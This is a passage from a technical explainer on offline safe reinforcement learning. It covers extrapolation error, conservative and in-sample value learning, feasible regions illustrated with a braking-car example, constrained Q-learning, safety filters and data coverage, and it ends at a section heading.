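# Offline safe reinforcement learning: learning value functions from logged data while avoiding unsafe states

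## Logged data, hazards and value functions

Reinforcement learning finds a decision rule by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its rule to earn more reward later. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a log, a fixed record of an earlier operator's actions and their results, and takes no actions of its own until training is over. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds that the finished rule should earn reward without entering hazardous states, and that nobody should have to enter those states to train it.

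The main reason to learn from logs is that a learner starting from nothing will eventually take an unsafe action, such as opening the wrong valve. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partly trained agents on production chemical plants because of safety and cost. It prefers historic process data to a simulator because simulators capture a real plant's behaviour poorly. Such data can include operating histories, batch records or runs under several control strategies, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as other areas where fresh data are expensive, slow or high-stakes to collect.

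A log provides evidence only about what its operators did, and this limitation causes most of the technical difficulty in offline safe reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and the ordinary target

In a toy problem, a car drives towards a wall. Its state is a pair of whole numbers (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At each step the driver brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, though v never drops below zero. If the new v is greater than d, the car crashes. Otherwise it moves forward by the new v.

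A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the actions in the log, whether they came from a person, a controller or a mixture of several. The log is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the state that followed.

Rewards arrive over time, so comparing courses of action requires combining them into a single number. This is usually the discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount γ below 1. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. Every policy has its own V and Q. The goal is to learn those of the best policy, because an agent can then act well by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

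The best policy's Q satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training turns that condition into a regression. For each logged transition it computes the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and adjusts Q(s, a) towards it, usually by shrinking the squared difference. Then it recomputes the targets with the improved Q and repeats. This is the ordinary target. The states, actions and rewards in it come from the log, but the Q inside the maximum is the learner's own current estimate, and nothing restricts a′ to actions that anybody ever took.

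### How the maximum goes wrong

In this example, the car is at (6, 3). The reward for each step is the distance covered, a crash carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. In the log, drivers at (6, 3) sometimes braked and sometimes coasted, but never accelerated.

| Action at (6, 3) | Next state | Rewards under the best driving from then on | True Q | Learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
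| brake | (4, 2) | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| coast | (3, 3) | 3, 2, 1 | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| accelerate | (2, 4) | 4, −10 | −5.00 | 5.88 |

Coasting, for instance, is worth 3 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 1 = 5.61. The last entry in the table, the value of accelerating, is extrapolated. A neural network outputs a value for every action, including those missing from its training data. Here the two values it could learn rise by 0.27 from braking to coasting, so a network that extrapolates linearly outputs 5.88 for accelerating. That is the highest of the three values, so the learned policy speeds up towards a wall that it can no longer avoid.

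The error also spreads to earlier states. A car that coasts from (9, 3) lands in (6, 3) with a reward of 3, so its correct target is 3 + 0.9 · 5.61 = 8.05. The learner fits 3 + 0.9 · 5.88 = 8.29, and this inflated value then raises the targets of states that lead to (9, 3). Discounting shrinks the error at each step, but each state can add a new one. If an untried action looked better by 0.27 in every state along a long run, the excess in the targets would settle at 0.9 · 0.27 / (1 − 0.9), about 2.4, which is nine times the original error.

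Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave this the name extrapolation error. Guesses about untried actions need not lean upwards, as they point out. Some will be too low. But a maximum over many noisy guesses tends to land on one that is too high, which is how noise without any direction becomes a lasting overestimate. A learner that can act has a cure for this: it tries the overrated action, gets a disappointing reward, and corrects itself. With a fixed log the correction never comes. (And in the car's case the correction would have been a crash, so the cure was not available to begin with.)

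Their experiments on a simulated one-legged hopper used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control at the time. A second DDPG agent learned from the same transitions as the first, as the first collected them. The only difference was that the second agent never acted on its own estimates, and it did much worse in every trial. When the learner was given a log of a million transitions from an expert, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task at all.

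### Pessimism and in-sample learning

Repairs can act on the policy or on the values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) makes the same distinction. To repair the policy, Fujimoto and his co-authors trained a generative model to propose only actions resembling those in the log, then picked the one with the highest Q-value. Two ideas for repairing the values have lasted.

Pessimism assigns low values to actions the log does not support. In conservative Q-learning, or CQL, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the squared error:

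α · (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over logged actions)

The distribution μ favours actions with high current values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the sum lowers Q for actions that μ favours and raises it for actions that are common in the log. If Q were a table, each update would give the usual target minus α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1), where β(a|s) is the share of logged choices in state s that went to action a. With α = 0.1 and μ spread evenly over three actions, an action that makes up 1% of the choices loses 3.2 points, while one that makes up 60% gains 0.04. An action that never appears in the log has no squared-error term to counter the penalty, so in a table its value would fall without limit. In the car's case, this is more than enough to bring down the 5.88.

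Kumar and colleagues prove that when α is large enough, the policy's estimated value, averaged over the actions it takes, is lower than its true value. Single entries of Q can still be too high, as the 0.04 suggests. A more basic concern for safety is that the penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on how dangerous it is. It lowers the value of a rarely used emergency manoeuvre as much as that of a rarely used stunt.

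In-sample learning avoids the question of what untried actions are worth by never asking it. The simplest version replaces the maximum in the target with the Q of the action that the log shows next. That is harmless, but it yields the value of the behaviour policy, mediocre choices included, when the aim was to improve on it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to approach the best logged action while still evaluating only logged ones. Their method, IQL, fits V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions with a lopsided squared error, the expectile loss:

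L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. Errors are therefore weighted by τ when V is below Q and by 1 − τ when V is above Q, so setting τ above one half pushes the fitted V upwards.

Suppose the log contains two actions in some state, equally often, worth 2 and 6. The best fit m satisfies τ · (6 − m) = (1 − τ) · (m − 2), which gives m = 2 + 4τ. At τ = 0.5 this is the plain average, 4. At τ = 0.9 it is 5.6, and at 0.99 it is 5.96. As τ approaches 1, the fit approaches 6, the best value in the log, but cannot exceed it. For any τ below 1, the fit also depends on how often each action appears. If the good action accounts for only a tenth of the records, the fit is 4 at τ = 0.9 and 5.67 at τ = 0.99. A good action that is rare in the log therefore counts for less than it should, and raising τ to compensate makes the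 estimate depend on fewer and fewer records.

IQL then fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues fit V and Q separately because applying an asymmetric loss to the whole target would make a poor action look good if it once led to a good state by chance. Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate logged actions, with weights that grow exponentially in Q(s, a) − V(s).

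Neither repair is a safety method. In-sample learning keeps the policy close to the actions that operators took in the logged data, which is reassuring only to the extent that those operators were careful.

### Offline value learning in 2025 and 2026

These two methods remain reference points, and IQL is still used as a component. The safe method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) uses IQL unchanged to learn reward values. How well both methods work depends heavily on the task and the logged data.

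The broadest evidence comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets and found that none dominated. IQL did best on logs generated by reinforcement-learning agents but was much less competitive on human demonstrations. CQL came last overall in continuous control. On Atari games, CQL came third, and imitating the better trajectories in the log, without a value function, came first. Given these results, anyone whose log comes from human operators should probably run an imitation baseline before trusting a learned Q.

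Methods have improved on harder problems, but unevenly. Many 2026 papers use OGBench, a suite of simulated manipulation and navigation tasks. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports 98% success on one group of OGBench tasks and 10% on another, which involves rearranging three cubes. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) learns the whole distribution of future reward, whereas Q gives only its mean. It raises the average on OGBench's state-based tasks to 63.2, from 51.2 for the previous distributional method.

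More data alone does not close the gap. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated logs of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size, and removed other obstacles such as learning from images. All four standard methods they tested still failed completely on the hardest of four tasks. Enlarging the best method's networks to as many as 591 million parameters did not solve the problem either. They attribute the failures to the feedback described above, in which every target inherits the error of the next state's estimate and the errors accumulate over a long task. Summing several logged rewards before adding an estimate from Q passes errors on fewer times, and this helped considerably.

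Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, extend this idea by repeatedly halving each logged trajectory and learning the shorter pieces first. A stretch of 1,024 steps then needs about ten levels of dependence, while step-by-step targets may need a thousand. On the five hardest OGBench tasks, the best average score rose from 55 to 64. Learning safety values presumably involves the same difficulty when a hazard comes many steps after the decision that made it unavoidable.

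All of these scores call for caution because of how the algorithms were tuned. Omi and colleagues tried up to 200 settings per algorithm and dataset, judged each by running the policy in the simulator, and recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the field has never defined how much of this tuning a method may use, and proposes reporting performance at stated levels of it. In a game, the amount of tuning matters only for reporting, but on a chemical plant each trial deployment could cause the accident that learning from logged data was supposed to prevent.

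### Unsafe, unrecoverable and safe states

So far we have treated a crash as just a large negative reward. Safe learning treats it separately from reward, which first requires a distinction that is easy to see in the car example.

An unsafe state is one that itself breaks the safety rule, which for the car means having hit the wall. An unrecoverable state breaks no rule yet, but every course of action from it ends in an unsafe state. Papers usually call such states infeasible. The state (2, 3), two units from the wall at speed 3, is an example. If the driver brakes, the speed falls to 2 and the car moves up against the wall at (0, 2). If the driver brakes again, the speed falls to 1, which still exceeds the remaining distance of 0, so the car hits the wall. Coasting or accelerating at (2, 3) would cause the crash one step sooner.

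The boundary has a simple formula. A car at speed v that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 units before it stops, and that sum is v(v − 1)/2. So the car can still stop exactly when

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

and no cleverer driving beats constant braking. At speed 3 it needs 3 units, so (3, 3) is safe and (2, 3) is lost. All the states that satisfy the inequality form the feasible region, the set from which some policy can stay safe for good, and a safe state is a state inside it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the continuous counterpart, v² ≤ 2·a·d, where a is the strongest available braking. The toy car's condition is slightly looser because the car sheds speed before it moves.

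The same inequality determines which actions are safe. After an action that results in speed v′, the car will be in the feasible region if d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. At (6, 3), braking needs 3 units, coasting 6 and accelerating 10, so the safe action set contains braking and coasting. At (3, 3) it contains only braking, and at (2, 3) it is empty.

A crash can become unavoidable long before it happens. At (20, 7) the car is one unit short of the 21 it needs to stop. Under full braking it completes five steps without crashing, then crashes on the sixth, when it has nearly stopped. A log that ends after five steps doesn't record the crash, and a controller that looks only a few steps ahead misses it too. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) plots the behavior of a braking controller that plans five steps ahead. The controller keeps pursuing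 its objective, and by the time it brakes as hard as it can, no control within the car's limits would prevent the collision.

Papers define terms differently, which matters when comparing their claims. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) call any state "safe" if it currently satisfies the rule, which would include (2, 3), and they define feasibility relative to a given policy. The feasible set for one policy can be much smaller than the full feasible region. If a driver always coasts, for example, it contains only the states where the car is already standing still. Hao, Liu and Xu also learned the boundary for their own braking car by letting it drive in simulation, and compared it with the boundary given by maximum braking. The two agreed over most of the state space, and the larger deviations were confined to regions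 the car had seldom explored, which a learner with a fixed log cannot go back to.

### Hard constraints and cost limits

A hard constraint must hold at every step, so a crash is never allowed. A cost limit assigns a cost to each violation and bounds the expected total over an episode. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten complies. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, found that all earlier safe offline methods they knew of used cost limits, and argued that safety-critical industry cannot accept this. In theory, a limit of zero would make the two forms equivalent. In practice, they note, the expected cost is never negative and must be learned, so small errors keep the estimate from being exactly zero and hardly any state appears to meet the limit. Cost limits suit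 wear or energy use, where the total matters, but the feasible region is more useful for avoiding collisions with walls.

### What the practitioner may know

The remaining task is to find out which actions are safe. Its difficulty depends on prior knowledge and on what the log contains.

Sometimes an engineer can specify which actions are safe. For the car, one inequality is enough, and the maximum in the target can then range over only the actions that satisfy it.

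Often there is no such formula, but the log includes violations. Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both start from logs that mix safe and unsafe trajectories. Recorded crashes are very informative. A crash from (0, 2) suggests that (2, 3) may also be unsafe, and with enough such records a learner can trace the boundary of the unsafe states backwards from the wall.

In the remaining case, nobody has the formula and the log contains no violations. Well-run facilities tend towards this case. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes data centres whose operational and safety limits restrict the states they visit, so records made under routine rule-based control cover few states and actions. Such a log contains plenty of information about how to run the system normally but almost no direct evidence of where the danger begins. If no driver ever accelerated at (6, 3), the records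 look the same whether accelerating there is fatal or those drivers just never chose to do it.

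## Learning values when the safe actions are known

If an engineer has a formula for the safe actions, as with the braking car, a program can compute the set of safe actions for any state, including states that no driver ever visited. The engineer then needs the log only to estimate how much reward the safe actions bring, not to find where the danger begins.

### The safe target

Ordinary value learning needs one change. For each logged transition, the target becomes

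r + γ · max over a′ in A_safe(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

where A_safe(s′) is the safe action set in the next state. The regression stays as it was, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest Q in A_safe(s).

The safe action set at (6, 3) excludes accelerating, whose extrapolated value of 5.88 inflated the ordinary learner's target. The maximum is now 5.61, the value of coasting, so the target for coasting from (9, 3) to (6, 3) is the correct 8.05 instead of 8.29. The network may still output 5.88 for accelerating, but no target uses that value.

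Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, called this update Constrained Q-learning. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used the same maximum in their Bellman equation and pointed out that the safety rule turns the problem into an ordinary one in which different states offer different actions. That is probably the best way to think about it. A chess program handles illegal moves the same way, by leaving them out of the moves it considers.

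The safe target solves only part of the extrapolation problem. At (10, 3), accelerating needs 10 units and is safe. But if the log contains no examples of it, its Q-value is still a guess, and the maximum can pick that guess when it is too high. Pessimism and in-sample learning therefore remain useful, and the log still has to cover the safe actions that matter.

### Why the updates settle on one answer

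The process converges even though each target contains an estimate that training is still changing. To prove this, take any two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and let Δ be the largest gap between them over all pairs of a feasible state and a safe action.

In a given next state, let a₁ be the safe action with the highest Q₁. Its Q₂ value is at most Δ lower, so the maximum of Q₂ is at least the maximum of Q₁ minus Δ. The same holds with the two functions swapped, so the maxima differ by at most Δ. This requires both maxima to be taken over the same set of actions. The reward cancels because it is the same in both targets. If the next state is random, averaging over the possibilities cannot increase this bound. Multiplying by γ then shrinks it, so after one update the two functions differ by at most γΔ.

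Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of up to 10 falls below 1 after 22 rounds and below 0.1 after 44. The update also has at most one fixed point, meaning a value function that it leaves unchanged. If two fixed points were Δ apart, the update would leave them Δ apart but also bring them within γΔ of each other, so Δ must be zero.

This fixed point gives the highest values that any safe policy can achieve. The values of any policy that takes only safe actions satisfy a similar equation, with the average of Q over the policy's choices in place of the maximum. An average never exceeds the maximum of the numbers in it, so if both updates start from the same Q, the safe update produces values at least as high in every round and in the limit. No safe policy can therefore have higher values than the fixed point. The policy that always takes the safe action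 with the highest value achieves the fixed point, because its average equals the maximum.

All of this assumes exact updates for every safe action in every feasible state. A table comes close if the log covers those states and actions well enough, but a neural network fitted to a finite log makes errors that can undo the shrinking from each update.

### Recent versions of the restricted update

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove the contraction and optimality results in full for a slightly different update. In the RECREG framework, a backup policy takes over whenever a proposed action looks too risky. The update keeps unsafe actions in the maximum but fixes their value at zero. It is still a contraction, because two value functions cannot differ at an entry fixed at zero. The optimality result holds only if rewards are never negative. If every step has a reward of -1, for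 example, a safe route with three steps left has a negative value, so it ranks below a forbidden action with a value of zero.

Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes non-negative rewards, so as stated it does not apply to MediaStreaming, one of their test environments, where average returns are about −21. Adding a constant to every reward would make the rewards non-negative, but in a task that can end, it also changes what the agent should do, because longer episodes collect the constant more often. Leaving unsafe actions out of the maximum avoids this problem and seems the better implementation.

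RECREG also defines safety by probability. An action counts as safe if, under the safest possible continuation, the chance of ever breaking the rule stays below a threshold. When the transition probabilities are known, a program can compute the safe actions before learning starts. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, an earlier method that uses the same knowledge, in four small environments. RECREG earned higher reward in all of them, with the widest margin in ColourBombV2 (26.3 against 19.0). It met the required safety probability in three of the four. In MediaStreaming it reached 0.951 against a required 0.96, a shortfall within the reported error. Both learners gathered their own experience, so the comparison tests the restricted update but provides little evidence about learning from a log.

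*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the safe maximum for controllers that cannot observe the full state, such as an insulin pump that receives glucose readings but no information about the meals that affect them. The paper assumes the contraction without proving it, but the argument above proves it wherever the safe set is never empty. The controller used in practice differs from the theory. It subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from the reward during training and applies the risk threshold when it chooses an action.

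A known set of safe actions, A_safe, stays fixed while Q changes, which avoids a convergence problem that arises when safety has to be learned. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) learn a safety value alongside the reward value and use it as a cap, so that a policy gets no credit for reward beyond what its own safety supports. The update is a contraction while the safety value is held fixed. But the safety value depends on the current policy, and a tiny change in Q can switch that policy to a different action and make the safety value jump, so the combined update is not guaranteed to be a contraction. Rao and colleagues recover convergence by learning the safety value on a much faster timescale than the reward value, but the proof is considerably more complex.

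### Why nobody has to crash

The target for a safe action uses the value of the next state, which depends only on the safe actions there. The values of later states also depend only on safe actions. If every safe action leads to a state that also has a safe action, a property called closure, this chain of states never reaches a hazard.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every possible next state lies in the feasible region. Even a small chance of leaving the region therefore makes an action unsafe.

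Closure means that the values of safe actions in feasible states form a self-contained system of equations. In the car example, braking and coasting at (6, 3) would still be worth 5.34 and 5.61 if the crash penalty were raised from 10 to 10,000 or every crash were deleted from the log, so we can learn these values without knowing how bad a crash is. In a table, logged transitions that begin with an unsafe action have no effect on these values. Dropping those transitions is sensible with a neural network, because fitting a large penalty at one state can disturb the estimates at neighbouring states.

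By contrast, a learner that relies on penalties discovers that an action is bad only when its data contains a penalty for it, and it must discover this separately for each hazard. The engineer's formula makes records of penalties unnecessary, but the log must still show what happens after safe actions, including ones close to the boundary, which careful operators may have avoided.

### The cost of adding safety at the end

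Kalweit and colleagues use the term "safe policy extraction" for leaving value learning unchanged and removing unsafe actions only when the policy acts. They use a small tree to show how this can go wrong.

The agent comes to an early fork with an upper and a lower branch. The lower branch leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper branch leads to a late fork, where one path passes through an unsafe state and ends with a reward of 3, while the other stays safe and ends with a reward of 1. No other step earns a reward, and we ignore discounting for simplicity.

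| Method | Upper branch at the early fork | Lower branch | Path taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, no safety check | 3 | 2 | upper, through the unsafe state | 3 |
| Ordinary values, unsafe actions removed when acting | 3 | 2 | upper, then the safe path | 1 |
| Safe target | 1 | 2 | lower | 2 |

With ordinary values, the upper branch looks better because it seems to lead to 3. Turning onto it is safe, so a safety check at the early fork allows it. At the late fork, the check removes the unsafe path, but by then the agent can no longer reach the reward of 2 on the lower branch. With the safe target, the late fork is worth only 1. This value carries back to the early fork, so the agent takes the lower branch.

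Kalweit and colleagues also built larger trees with up to ten tempting branches and compared Constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one tempting branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

The shortcut can lose more reward when the ordinary values of safe actions are further above their safe values. Ordinary values are never lower, because the ordinary maximum ranges over more actions. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. An agent that picks the safe action with the highest ordinary value gives up at most δ of safe value in any one decision, and at most δ/(1 − γ) over a whole run. If the best unrestricted behaviour is safe from every state that safe actions can reach, δ is zero and the shortcut loses no reward. The loss can be large when unsafe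 behaviour earns more reward, as it does for a car rewarded for covering distance quickly.

This matters for current offline methods. Keswani and colleagues, for example, learn reward values with unmodified IQL. In the tree, on a log that mixes safe and unsafe trajectories, IQL could credit the upper branch with 3, because somebody walked the unsafe path and collected the reward. On a log of complete, violation-free trajectories it could not, since nobody took that path. (Other offline methods, among them the FISOR of Zheng and colleagues, estimate the feasible region from the log and, as Rao and colleagues describe them, steer task-driven actions into it.)

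Rao and colleagues point out another drawback: control becomes jittery, because a policy trained without regard to safety keeps pushing towards the boundary and a filter keeps pulling it back.

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained without any knowledge of the safety filter can still be optimal among safe policies. In their setting, however, the filter already runs during training and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one before it takes effect. In the tree, an agent that tried the unsafe path would end up on the path worth 1, so it would learn from experience that the upper branch is worth 1 and would take the lower one. A fixed log contains no such experience unless its operators worked under the same filter, so an offline learner has to put the restriction into the target.

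If a filter was running, the log used for the safe target should record the executed action rather than the proposed one. Suppose a driver at (6, 3) presses the accelerator and an interlock brakes instead. If the log stores the driver's command, the learner pairs "accelerate" with the results of braking and assigns it a value of 5.34. The resulting policy is safe only behind an identical interlock, which is why Oh and colleagues deploy the policy and filter together. Goodall and Belardinelli also object that, while the filter is still imperfect, treating the command as the executed action can leave a policy stuck proposing unsafe actions with high expected reward. RECREG therefore trains on the executed action and separately assigns zero to the rejected one.

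### Constrained Q-learning on the motorway

Kalweit and colleagues tested their method on lane changes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. These early experiments are still instructive because every method trained on the same fixed batch of 500,000 transitions, which a random exploratory policy had generated.

The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right. A separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward was 1 at the desired speed and fell in proportion to the deviation from it. Three rules limited the actions. A lane change had to leave a safe time gap according to a traffic model and could not take the car off the road. The car had to keep right when there was enough free road ahead. For comfort, it could change lanes at most twice in ten seconds.

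Kalweit and colleagues tested the agents in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agent trained with the safe target was the only one to obey all the rules at every step, and it drove close to the desired speed. The agent that applied the rules only when acting did worst, never changing lanes in any run. One likely reason is that its values were based on later manoeuvres that the rules would forbid. Kalweit and colleagues also tried adding penalties to the reward or the training loss, with 50 settings of the weights for each. The resulting agents either drove fast with many violations or followed the rules but drove slowly.

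The differences in violations come from the rules on comfort and keeping right, not from near-crashes. The penalty-based agents also had the lane-change safety check switched on when they acted, so none of them broke that rule. The experiment supports the claim about reward, that an agent plans better when its values already take the rules into account.

A second experiment used the highD dataset, which contains 147 hours of aerial recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Kalweit and colleagues extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change and sampled them every two seconds, which gave about 20,000 transitions, including 5,000 lane changes. Lane changes therefore made up roughly a quarter of the logged actions, far more than in ordinary driving, which presumably helped the learner estimate their value.

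In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, the agent trained on this small human log performed as well as the one trained in the simulator. The difference was larger with 50 or more vehicles, but the human-log agent still outperformed the agent that had trained in the simulator and applied the rules only when acting. So a log of normal human driving can be enough when the rules are supplied separately, at least for a policy that chooses among three manoeuvres. The policy was not tested in a real car.

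The comfort rule does not quite fit the theory above. The number of lane changes in the next ten seconds depends on the policy's future actions, so the set of permitted actions changes as the policy improves, and the two maxima in the contraction argument are no longer taken over the same set. Kalweit and colleagues prove convergence for a related procedure that alternates between evaluating and improving the policy, and they leave further theory to later work.

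### What the set has to satisfy

The safety claim assumes that the safe action set is correct, has closure, and is never empty in a state the policy can reach. It also assumes that the system starts inside the feasible region.

Closure is the easiest to break by accident. An engineer might write the rule "an action is safe if it does not cause a crash on this step". At (3, 2) this rule permits all three actions. If the driver accelerates, the speed rises to 3, which does not exceed the distance, and the car moves up to the wall at (0, 3). A crash is then unavoidable, because even braking leaves a speed of 2 with no distance left.

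The safe set at (0, 3) is empty under the engineer's rule, so there is no maximum to use in the target and the program needs another value. Many programs would treat the state as the end of the episode and use zero. This gives the following values at (3, 2).

| Action at (3, 2) | Next state | Value with the one-step rule | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | (2, 1) | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| coast | (1, 2) | 2.90 | 2.90 |
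| accelerate | (0, 3) | 3.00 | −6.00 |

The estimated value of accelerating is higher by a tenth of a point, so the learned policy accelerates and drives into the wall. Braking is overvalued as well, because the rule permits accelerating from (2, 1) into (0, 2), where a crash is also unavoidable. The learner applied the given rule correctly when computing every target.

The solution is to remove every action that could lead to a state with no permitted actions, check whether this leaves any other states with none, and repeat until nothing changes. For the car, the remaining actions are those that satisfy the original inequality, d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The pruning can take several rounds. For example, the state (20, 7) loses its last permitted action only in the fifth. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal any unsafe action, and they also use the example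 of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance.

The same mistake could occur in insulin dosing. In the theoretical part of their paper, Liu and colleagues call a dose safe if it carries little risk of low blood sugar at the next step, and their controller acts every three minutes. Because insulin works with a delay and a pump cannot remove it, a dose could meet this definition and still make low blood sugar unavoidable later. Their working system predicts risk over a short horizon of several steps, which helps to the extent that the horizon covers the delay.

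If every state has at least one safe action, closure holds automatically, because no action can lead to a state without one. Amani and colleagues assume this and suggest that the known safe action could be a company's current practice. Kalweit and colleagues also assume it when they stipulate that "Driving straight is always safe". This stipulation ensures that their set of safe actions is never empty, but whether it is true on a real road depends on the separate controller that keeps the distance and on the other drivers. The assumption fails in the braking car example, where the state (0, 3) has no safe action.

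A deployed controller still needs a plan for when the set of permitted actions is empty, because predictions can be wrong. Liu and colleagues' method then takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, ignoring reward, until a permitted action reappears. This is reasonable, but none of the guarantees above apply in the meantime.

The requirement of a safe start tends to get too little attention. If a human driver hands over control at (2, 3), even the best policy will crash. Oh and colleagues require every episode to begin inside the feasible region, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder when the system takes over from a person halfway through a task.

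The set of safe actions also has to stay correct over time. Oh and colleagues assume that the dynamics do not change. If an engineer derives the set from the stopping distance on a dry road, it will be wrong when it rains, and a policy that has learned to use all the available distance will have no margin for the error.

### Errors in the set

In practice the set will be slightly wrong. Errors in the two directions have quite different consequences.

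Leaving out actions that are in fact safe lowers the values. Suppose the engineer adds a margin of one unit and requires d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2 + 1, which is the same as moving the wall one unit closer. Coasting at (6, 3) is no longer allowed, and the value of the state drops from 5.61 to 4.61. A safe policy exists that earns exactly this lower value. The main danger is that a margin can leave some states with no allowed action. At (3, 3) the driver can still stop by braking at once, but no action is allowed under the stricter rule, so a car that starts there depends on the fallback.

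Including an unsafe action is worse, and how much worse depends on the log. If the log contains crashes that followed this action, with their penalties, the learner fits a low value to it. The maximum then comes from another action, and the mistake may do no damage. If the log contains no crashes, the learner has to extrapolate the value. For example, wrongly allowing acceleration at (6, 3) brings back the value of 5.88, which inflates the value one step earlier to 8.29. A log from careful operators therefore offers the least protection against this mistake.

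Replacing the set with a preference does not remove this risk. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a soft version that weights each action by how likely a safe behaviour policy is to take it:

r + γ · λ · ln( sum over a′ of w(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ) )

They prove that this update also has a single fixed point. To keep the mathematics well defined, they give every action at least a small positive weight, even those that the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose that at (6, 3) braking and coasting have weights of 0.495 each and accelerating has 0.01. With λ = 1, the soft maximum is 5.49, and accelerating's inflated value of 5.88 hardly affects it. With λ = 0.01, it is 5.83, well above the best safe action's value of 5.61. A small λ brings the soft maximum closer to a true maximum but also increases the influence of the untried action's inflated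 value. An engineer who knows which actions are safe can give the unsafe ones a weight of zero, and the soft target then approaches the safe target as λ shrinks.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues give some idea of how the two kinds of error compare. They used two imperfect filters to train a simulated car on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside walls. One filter used a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, which can mistake safe states for unsafe ones and vice versa. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop. This second filter may reject safe actions, but every action it allows has a fallback that worked in simulation.

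The car with the neural filter still broke the rules, but less often than the unfiltered baselines. The car with the simulation check never broke them in five training runs on each task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method, so being too strict did not measurably reduce reward on these tasks. However, the check needs an accurate simulator, and many people use logs because they do not have one.

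## Checking what the log has to cover

A formula for the safe actions determines which actions the learner may consider, but the learner still has to estimate the values of those actions from the log. Even a log with millions of transitions can lack the few needed for this. For example, records of cars cruising a hundred units from the wall don't help the learner choose between braking and coasting at (6, 3).

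### The coverage ratio

The usual measure of coverage compares a policy with the log, one state-action pair at a time. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a run of the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. Let μ(s, a) be the same number for the logged runs. The coverage ratio of the policy is

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) defines this ratio the same way, apart from a constant that cancels. Most papers call it the concentrability coefficient. It equals 1 when the log came from the policy itself. A value of 20 means that some state-action pair is twenty times rarer in the log than in the policy's own runs. If the policy visits one pair that the log lacks, the ratio is infinite, however large the log is.

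### Every policy, or one good one

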